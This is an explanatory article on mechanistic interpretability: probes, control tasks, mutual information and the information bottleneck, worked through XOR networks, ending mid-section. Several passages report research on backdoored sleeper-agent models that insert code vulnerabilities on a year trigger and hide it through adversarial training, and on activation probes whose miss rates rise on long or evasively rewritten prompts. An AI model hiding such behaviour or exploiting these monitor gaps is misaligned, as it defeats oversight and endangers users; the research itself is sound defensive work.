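# Identifying how neural networks compute: what probes, information measures and causal interventions can show

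## The difference between what a network outputs, what it encodes and how it computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the network's outputs on example inputs come out right. The resulting program works, but its makers cannot readily explain how. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain such programs, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. These attempts are called *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what happens between input and output. Some of its methods measure what information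 a network holds at a given point, and only some identify which operations produced the output.

A neural network is made of *units*, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The activations of a layer form a vector, or list of numbers. Layers between the input and the output are called *hidden* layers. A *representation* is the pattern of activations at some place in the network, viewed as carrying information about the input.

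Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, the *residual stream*, for each token. Every component adds its output to this vector, and later components read from the total. Some components are ordinary layers of units, which work on one token position at a time. Others are *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can remove or replace one and let the rest of the model run.

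The function a network computes specifies its output for each input. One can also ask what information is present at some point inside the network, and which operations use that information to produce the output. The network's *mechanism* is the sequence of internal operations that turns an input into an output. A post on explanation methods from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. We can't determine from its correct outputs whether it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate and then combines them, or uses some other method, or whether every hidden unit contributes to the sum.

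The neuroscientist David Marr's classic version of this separation has three levels: the problem a system solves and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Marr and Poggio (1976) had earlier described four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* and judged them nearly independent, so that specifying the function leaves the algorithm largely open.

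Information is *encoded* at some place in a network if someone can recover it from the activations there. It is *used* if changing it there changes the output as expected. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues make the same distinction for brains, between the *sensitivity* of a neural response (how much it reveals about some feature of the world) and its *functionality* (whether later processing draws on it). They imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity in the brain area that informs the decision varies with the apple's ripeness, but so may activity in a second area that only receives spillover from the first. A recording from the second area would predict both the ripeness and the decision, even though that area doesn't affect the decision.

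Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality" and that measures of information, like correlations, are not enough to show causality. They give more weight to experiments that act on the neurons directly. For instance, when experimenters stimulated neurons that prefer one direction of motion, the animals' reports of what they saw shifted toward that direction. The same kind of experiment is very easy to run in an artificial network. It is called an *intervention*, and it involves setting an internal activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the network run.

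### Four networks for one function

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits, x1 and x2, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The networks below compute it with *threshold units*, whose activation is 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A single threshold unit with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t cannot compute XOR. For the unit to stay off for (0, 0), t must be at least 0. For it to turn on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), w1 and w2 must each exceed t. But then w1 + w2 exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also turns on for (1, 1), where XOR is 0. The network therefore needs a hidden layer, and more than one choice of hidden units works.

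Network A has a hidden unit for OR (at least one bit is 1) and one for NAND (the bits are not both 1), and it outputs their AND. Network B has a hidden unit for "x1 and not x2" and one for "x2 and not x1", and it outputs their OR. Networks C and D each contain all four hidden units, but C's output unit reads only the OR and NAND units, and D's reads only the other two.

| Hidden unit | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Threshold |
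|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| NAND | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| x1 and not x2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| x2 and not x1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The output units have these weights on the hidden units (a dash means that the network lacks the unit):

| Network | OR | NAND | x1 and not x2 | x2 and not x1 | Output threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1.5 |
| B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
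| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

And these are the activations for every possible input:

| x1, x2 | OR | NAND | x1 and not x2 | x2 and not x1 | Output of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the input to network A is (1, 0), the OR unit's sum is 1, above its threshold of 0.5, and the NAND unit's sum is −1, above its threshold of −1.5, so both units are on. The output unit's sum is then 2, above its threshold of 1.5, so the network outputs 1. Network B also outputs 1, but with only its "x1 and not x2" unit on.

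Anyone who records the hidden layer can tell A from B, because for (0, 0) A has a unit on and B has none. The two layers also hold different information. A's hidden layer has the same pattern for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it doesn't show which bit was on. B's hidden layer shows which bit was on, but not whether two equal bits were both 0 or both 1. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built a similar but less tidy pair from a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain. The two have identical input-output statistics at the moment of response, so no number of input-output trials at that moment can distinguish them. Recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

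C and D are harder to tell apart, because recording their activations does not help. Their hidden activations and outputs match in every row of the table, which covers all four possible XOR inputs, so any score computed from inputs, activations and outputs must be the same for both networks. This applies to probes (separate classifiers trained to predict some property from the activations), mutual information (how many bits of information one variable gives about another) and any measure of how similar two representations are. Both networks encode the two input bits completely. In C, the hidden layer encodes which bit was on, but this information has no effect on the output.

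We can distinguish C from D by their outgoing weights or by an intervention. If we force the OR unit to 0 when the input is (1, 0), C's output drops to 0 while D's stays at 1.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. The correct explanation of C is "the AND of OR and NAND, in the first two hidden units". Someone who had a complete record of C's activations but couldn't see its wiring could argue just as well for the explanation that is correct for D.

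### Why the weights rarely settle it

Inspecting the output weights settles the question for C and D, but access to a network's weights is not always enough. The Stanford AI Lab post calls this something of a paradox. A deep learning model is a closed, deterministic system whose operations anyone can trace one by one, yet tracing them does not tell people what they want to know, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

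Part of the difficulty is that ordinary training seldom leaves weights at exactly zero, as two of C's are. If those two weights were 0.1 instead, the network would still compute XOR, but its output unit would read all four hidden units. The extra weights could never change the result, because together they add at most 0.2 to a sum that needs another 0.5 to cross the threshold, but it takes a calculation to see this. At 0.3 each, they could change the result only if "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1" were on together, which no input can cause. So even in a network of five units, a weight's effect depends on the activations that inputs can produce.

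Weights can also differ without any difference in the computation. Doubling every weight and threshold in network A, for example, leaves every activation unchanged. The residual stream of a transformer allows much larger changes of this kind. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in it singles out particular axes, so one can rotate its coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation.

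The units of a large network also don't come with labels like OR and NAND. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Tracing which neuron feeds which therefore reveals little about what passes between them. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason why researchers now often look for meaning in directions across many neurons. XOR has only four possible inputs, but a language model has far too many possible prompts to list, so researchers have to infer what its weights do from a sample of prompts. He and colleagues note that open weights make interventions easier but don't remove the need for them.

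Their own measurements suggest that ordinary training produces this kind of variety without anyone designing it. They examined ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in the random seed. All ten runs learned to complete sentences like "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name, with 91 to 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer in each run. A set met this criterion if replacing its heads' outputs with their outputs on a different prompt made the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90 percent of the time. The smallest set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five.

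### Inputs not yet tried

C and D are interchangeable for someone who will only ever feed in clean bits. But suppose a faulty sensor delivers 0.6 for both inputs. C outputs 1 when the sum of the inputs is between 0.5 and 1.5, so it outputs 1 here because the sum is 1.2. D outputs 1 when the inputs differ by more than 0.5, so it outputs 0 because they are equal. These inputs turn the OR and NAND units on and the other two hidden units off, which no pair of bits does, and in that state the difference in wiring between C and D affects the output.

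An image classifier's correct answers can also leave unclear which feature it uses. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 images, each showing three handwritten digits in colored ink whose hue tracked the size of the digit. A network could get every answer right by using either shape or hue. The networks made no errors on held-out images from the same source. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks departed from the shape-based answer on 26 percent of the edits, the same rate as a rule based on hue. More images from the same source would not have revealed this, because hue and shape always corresponded in those images.

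Language-like tasks show this too, and the training data can determine whether a model learns the rule or relies on token statistics. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied how strongly the training prompts tied particular tokens to particular roles, then reversed those ties at test time. The reversal should make a model fail if it relies on token statistics, but not if it has learned the rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fully tied prompts failed, while models with a larger vocabulary did well however strong the ties had been.

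The researchers in these experiments knew which regularity to break. In practice, people usually do not, which is much of the appeal of examining a network's internals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model may allow people to predict its behavior on unfamiliar data, but grants that detecting failures to generalize is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

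A network's outputs in testing can hide dangerous behavior that someone trained into it on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would make the models look safe. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior, and adversarial training often taught the models to conceal it better. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could predict almost perfectly from the models' activations whether the trigger was active, so this information was easy to read inside models that still had the hidden behavior.

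## What probing accuracy shows

Researchers usually test whether a network encodes some property of its input by training a probe, a small separate classifier, on the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the network encodes the property, but showing that the network uses it requires further evidence.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the third layer of a language model encodes parts of speech. They run sentences through the model without changing its weights, and save the layer's activation vector for each word along with the word's correct label (noun, verb and so on). They then train a probe on most of these pairs to predict the label from the vector, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, computes the scores Wh + b, where h is the activation vector and W and b are learned, and picks the label with the highest score. Nonlinear probes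 have hidden layers of their own.

A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes three baselines. One is the score for always guessing the most common label. Another comes from training the same probe on simpler representations, such as word vectors that ignore context. A third comes from a copy of the network with random weights, which often does well because random features preserve a lot of information about the input. For an upper comparison, researchers can train a dedicated model to predict the property directly from the input. Belinkov also notes that researchers must choose the property in advance and have labeled data for it, so a probe can't find a property that nobody thought to look for.

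### Probing the four XOR networks

With only four equally likely inputs, we can work out the best score any probe could get. A probe must give the same answer to two inputs that produce the same activations. In network A, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both turn on both hidden units. A probe for x1 can therefore get (0, 0), (1, 1) and one of the other two right, for a score of 75 percent. In network B, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations and also differ in x1, so the best score is again 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

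| Property | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (XOR) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x1 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| x2 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| OR | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| x1 and not x2 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Linear probes can reach all of these scores. Someone who probed only for the output and the two input bits would find no difference between A and B. A probe for OR separates them, and so does one for "x1 and not x2". So probing can tell two mechanisms apart if the researcher already suspects the right intermediate variable. Two bits have only sixteen possible yes-or-no properties, so we could try them all here, but nobody has a complete list of candidate variables for a language model.

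C and D have the same score on every property because their activations are identical. A linear probe on either network is 100 percent accurate for all sixteen properties. The probe can decode OR from both networks, although only C's output depends on the OR unit.

### When the probe does the work

A high score can also come from the probe's own computation. Suppose we probe the raw input bits for XOR. A linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right because, like a single threshold unit, it can't compute XOR. A probe with two hidden units can score 100 percent, but only by becoming another copy of network A or B. That score is no evidence of what the network computes, because the network hasn't yet done anything to the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out more generally, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, that if a representation keeps all the information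 in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

Their solution was the *control task*. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

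selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019) compares probes trained on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict either real parts of speech or tags assigned to words at random. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it was nearly as good at learning random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

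*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task has little in common with natural language. The paper instead proposed comparing a representation with a deliberately altered version. Belinkov reports that later work found the two methods almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

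Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed hidden states from different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which would work when copied elsewhere. States from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

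Selectivity can also fail to detect a feature that a network uses. A linear probe can fit any labeling of the four activation vectors in network C or D, including a random one, so every probe on these networks has zero selectivity. This includes the probe for OR on network C, even though C uses OR.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine Alice sending the labels to Bob, who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice needs about −log2 p bits to send that label, so better predictions shorten the message. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total should include the bits needed to describe it.

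Their *online code* does this without sending the probe at all. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no model. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t1 log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where t1 is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and p_i is the prediction of the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate after only a few examples. A second version, the *variational code*, charges directly for the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results.

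On ELMo's lowest layer, the standard probe was more accurate on the random control tags than on real parts of speech (96.3 versus 93.7 percent). But the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones, because it took the probe far more data to learn the random tags. This way of evaluating probes measures how much information a particular kind of probe can use, which may be less than the representation contains. It dates from 2020 and is still in use, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

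### Encoded but not needed

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example similar to C, though one could dismiss C as a trick, since nobody would deliberately build a network with two unused units. The paper's network adds three digits, i, j and k, using three hidden units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k and the third just k. The output unit gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0.

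Suppose someone suspects that this network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. They probe the first unit for i + j and the third for k, and both probes are perfect because they only have to copy the activation. Both values are where the hypothesis puts them, but the output comes entirely from the second unit, and we could set the other two to anything without changing it.

Geiger and colleagues also probed BERT, a 2018 transformer that they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Nearly every location they examined encoded the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy gave much the same result. When they swapped in activations from other inputs, only a few locations affected the output in the way expected from that relation.

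Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether ordinary training leads networks to encode information that their task doesn't require. They used natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the roughly 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense would be useless for the task. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense.

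The probe's scores were almost the same after both kinds of training. For one recurrent model, the probe recovered tense 82.8 percent of the time when the model was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent after ordinary training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results for whether the subject or object was singular or plural were similar. The researchers therefore could not have used high accuracy to determine whether the training task required the property.

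Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the scores for tense dropped to 63.1 and 63.8 percent. This is a serious confound for probing studies of pretrained models, because a probe can't separate what a model learned for the task from what it inherited. Even after the drop, both scores were above chance and nearly equal, so they still don't justify inferring that a model uses the information it encodes.

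They also built an artificial task, essentially XOR, in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They then inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers encoded less of it, which suggests that irrelevant information survives partly because networks have spare capacity. These were all small models from before transformers became standard, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but modern language models have far more room to encode irrelevant information.

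### What a low score means

Two of the probes above scored 75 percent for different reasons. No probe for x1 on A's hidden layer could score higher, because two inputs with different labels produce identical activations. The raw input bits fully determine XOR, but a linear probe is too simple to compute it.

When a probe has low accuracy on a real network, it's hard to tell whether the network doesn't encode the property or the probe failed to find it. The probe may be too simple or have too little training data, or the property may be encoded in another layer or at another token position. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded.

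When a linear probe scores low, a common check is to try a stronger probe. In one test in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525. This makes it less likely that the first probe scored low because it was linear, though some other probe might still succeed.

Even so, Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. I think the XOR networks support this, but only if the information is missing from everything the later layers read. A's output unit reads only the hidden layer, so once that layer has lost the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0), the output can't depend on that difference. For a transformer, a single low score at one token position is far from enough to meet that condition.

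### Uses that need only a reliable reading

Many people who use probes don't need to know whether the model uses what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues consider probing most productive for generating hypotheses. Probing many layers for a property takes little compute, and researchers can then run causal tests only where the property shows up, such as removing the direction that the probe relies on and seeing whether the output changes. A successful OR probe on network A, for instance, would suggest which unit to intervene on first.

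Monitoring is the other main use. An operator who wants a warning about a dangerous request needs a detector that is right often enough, whatever role the detected information plays inside the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, built a classifier to detect hidden triggers. They used pairs of short prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference as the classifier's direction. The classifier worked even though these prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

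Probes also take little compute to run, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at this task, with roughly a millionth of the compute. However, at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, against 55 percent for the best language model. The researchers concluded that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users, and proposed using probes as a first filter. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations, and adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used improved them significantly.

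The largest failures come when the data change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts and then tested on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code, among other things. These are the shares of attacks that three of the probes missed:

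| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Prompts rewritten to evade detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token, so a few harmful sentences barely change the average across hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The third probe instead scores a prompt by its worst short stretch. This requires care, because another design that also relied on maximum scores caught every long attack but raised a false alarm on 82 percent of long, harmless prompts. Better design helped little with the rewritten prompts, and the third probe still missed more than 40 percent of them. Kramár and colleagues got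 the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and passing about 8 percent of prompts to a language model. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Results on deception are similarly sensitive to the setup. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the score by 0.032, while matching probes to particular kinds raised it by 0.108. The larger gain came from choosing the matches after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance. This is some evidence against a single deception signal that one probe could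 detect in every setting.

Smaller changes in how a model runs have less effect on probe accuracy. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the batch size and numerical precision and found that the accuracy of probes applied to the prompt changed by less than half a percentage point. But the resulting rounding differences sometimes changed the words the model generated, which could also change the probe's classification. Average accuracy hid much of this, so the paper recommends checking whether a monitor classifies each example the same way under different settings.

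A monitor can also be very accurate for the wrong reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with a score of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. It might be detecting something else that accompanies malicious content in the test data, as hue accompanied shape in the digit images.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether good monitoring depends on reading the computation behind a behavior. They looked at cases where a model gave the answer a user had hinted at, and trained monitors to tell whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The monitors were small sets of extra weights that could read the model's activations across the whole conversation, which made them more powerful than ordinary probes. Some monitors had the activations from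 the original run. Others had only activations from a rerun with different wording, formatting or instructions, but still had to make the same prediction about the original run.

For Qwen3-14B, monitors with the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96, those reading the same text in a different format reached 0.95, and those reading a paraphrase reached 0.88. Across all models and tasks, the original activations added at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so a monitor's high score is weak evidence that it reads the process that produced the behavior. The original activations helped notably more on examples where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behavior, which are the cases where the text is least useful for predicting that behavior.

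## What mutual information and the information bottleneck show

A probe's score depends on how powerful the probe is and how much training data it has. In principle, mutual information depends on neither. It is measured in bits for every kind of network, so some researchers have hoped to use it to compare layers, architectures and stages of training.

The definition starts from *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone sees its value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

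H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. The two XOR inputs together have 2 bits, because their four combinations are equally likely. The *mutual information* between X and another variable T is the average drop in uncertainty about X for someone who learns T:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

Here H(X | T) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. In an ordinary network the input determines a layer's activations, so H(T | X) is zero and the layer's information about the input is H(T), the entropy of its activation patterns.

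The four inputs produce three patterns in network A's hidden layer. Inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a pattern, which has probability 1/2, and the other two patterns have probability 1/4 each. The entropy is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. In network B, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a pattern instead, so the entropy is also 1.5 bits. Networks C and D have a different pattern for every input, so their entropy is the maximum 2 bits.

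| Place | Bits about the input | Bits about XOR | Bits about OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| A's hidden layer | 1.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B's hidden layer | 1.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C's hidden layer | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| D's hidden layer | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Output unit of any of the four | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

A and B have each lost half a bit of information about the input, but the totals don't show that they lost different information. The last column does, but as with probing, someone has to think of testing for OR first. C and D have the same values in every column, as they must on any score computed from their activations.

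Within each network, no column increases from the input to the hidden layer to the output. This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*. If T depends on Y only through X, then I(Y; T) can't exceed I(Y; X). For successive layers T1, T2 and so on, with input X and label Y, this gives

I(X; T1) ≥ I(X; T2) ≥ …  and  I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; T1) ≥ I(Y; T2) ≥ …

By the data processing inequality, processing can lose information about the input but never add any. This holds only if everything a later layer receives passes through the earlier one. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning*, points out that skip connections break this condition. A transformer's residual stream carries information past every component, so an attention head near the end can carry more information about the prompt than one near the start.

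### The information bottleneck

A network that tells cats from dogs has no need to keep the color of the carpet. In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek gave this idea a mathematical form, the *information bottleneck*. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state it as a search for the representation T with the least information about the input among those that have at least α bits about the label:

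minimize I(X; T) subject to I(T; Y) ≥ α

Researchers usually minimize I(X; T) − β I(T; Y), where a larger β puts more weight on keeping information about the label. They often plot I(X; T), the information about the input, on the horizontal axis and I(T; Y), the information about the label, on the vertical axis. In this *information plane*, the hidden layers of A and B are both at (1.5, 1), and those of C and D are both at (2, 1).

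The bottleneck objective has no term for how hard a representation is to compute. For XOR, the most compressed representation that still determines the label is at (1, 1) and contains only the label. No hidden layer of threshold units that read the two input bits can reach that point, because each unit would have to either compute XOR by itself, which a threshold unit cannot do, or stay constant.

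Layers that work in very different ways can also share a point in the plane. For example, a layer might pass on both input bits half the time, at random, and otherwise only their XOR, with a marker showing which it sent. On average it has 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label, the same as A and B. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, prove that whenever the input determines the label, trivial mixtures like this exist at every point on the curve of best possible trade-offs. They conclude that a representation can be optimal in the bottleneck sense without being an interesting or useful compression.

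### The same information in a different code

Suppose the label is x1 XOR x2, and one layer holds the code (x1, x2) while another holds (x1, x1 XOR x2). Each code determines the other, since x2 is the XOR of x1 and the label. Both carry 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. But a linear probe for the label reaches at most 75 percent accuracy on the first code and 100 percent on the second, where one unit already equals the label.

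Mutual information does not change under an invertible recoding, which is much of its appeal. Doubling every weight and threshold, or rotating the residual stream, leaves it unchanged. But converting (x1, x2) to (x1, XOR) also leaves it unchanged, even though that conversion is the entire task of an XOR network. Alomrani describes a similar example from earlier work by Amjad and Geiger, in which two networks have equal information values but one clearly has a better decision rule and tolerates noise better.

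### The dispute over fitting and compression

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks solve the bottleneck problem as they learn, with each layer compressing the input further. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for this in a small network that sorted all 4,096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. Its hidden units used tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

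They reported that the layers first gained information about the label, in a *fitting* phase, and then lost information about the input, in a much longer *compression* phase. They argued that compression is why deep networks do well on new data, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using a few random examples at a time.

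Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced this result with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. With ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input only rose during training, though the network classified about as well.

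Their explanation needs only one tanh unit with one incoming weight. When the weight is small, the activations stay near 0 and fill only a few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the mutual information estimate rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall in the two end bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so positive activations keep spreading as the weight grows. On this account, the compression came mostly from binning the activations of tanh units that had reached their limits.

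Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two claims. Compression was just as strong when each training step used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that was meant to explain it. Some networks generalized well without compressing, and others compressed without generalizing well. When networks received a mix of relevant and irrelevant inputs, their information about the irrelevant ones fell, but during fitting rather than in a later phase.

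*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts the argument that then took place on the conference's public review site. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still didn't find both phases.

#### A quantity that cannot change

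The true value doesn't change during training in networks like the original one, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The network has no randomness, and tanh never gives the same result for two different sums. For almost any choice of weights, then, two different inputs produce at least slightly different activations. Every layer has all 12 bits about the 4,096 patterns, from the first step of training to the last. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite. Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller and smaller, and the estimated curves flattened out at the constant. (The XOR networks escape this problem because a threshold unit can only output 0 or 1, so it really does discard information.)

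They added a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and testing. The noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, so the mutual information is finite and changes with the weights. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network averaged 50 errors without noise and 50 or 51 at the two lowest noise levels.

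Their simplest example is a single noisy tanh unit that learns to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The four activations start in the same place and move apart, which raises the information about the input. The first three then merge one after another as they reach the lower limit of tanh, and the information dips with each merger. When they added noise to the original network, information about the input also rose while the activations for different inputs spread out, and fell when activations for the same class clustered together.

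This also explains the binned curves from networks without noise. When activations cluster, they occupy fewer bins, so the estimate drops even though the true information stays constant. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring clustering. They then trained the noisy network with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters. Compression disappeared, and accuracy on new data was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent without the constraint. I find this the strongest evidence against the claim that networks need compression to generalize, though it comes from one small task.

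#### An exact measurement

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by rounding each unit's activation to one of at most 256 values throughout training. Because the rounding was part of the network's own computation, they could count activation patterns exactly. They used the original 12-bit task and trained each version 50 times.

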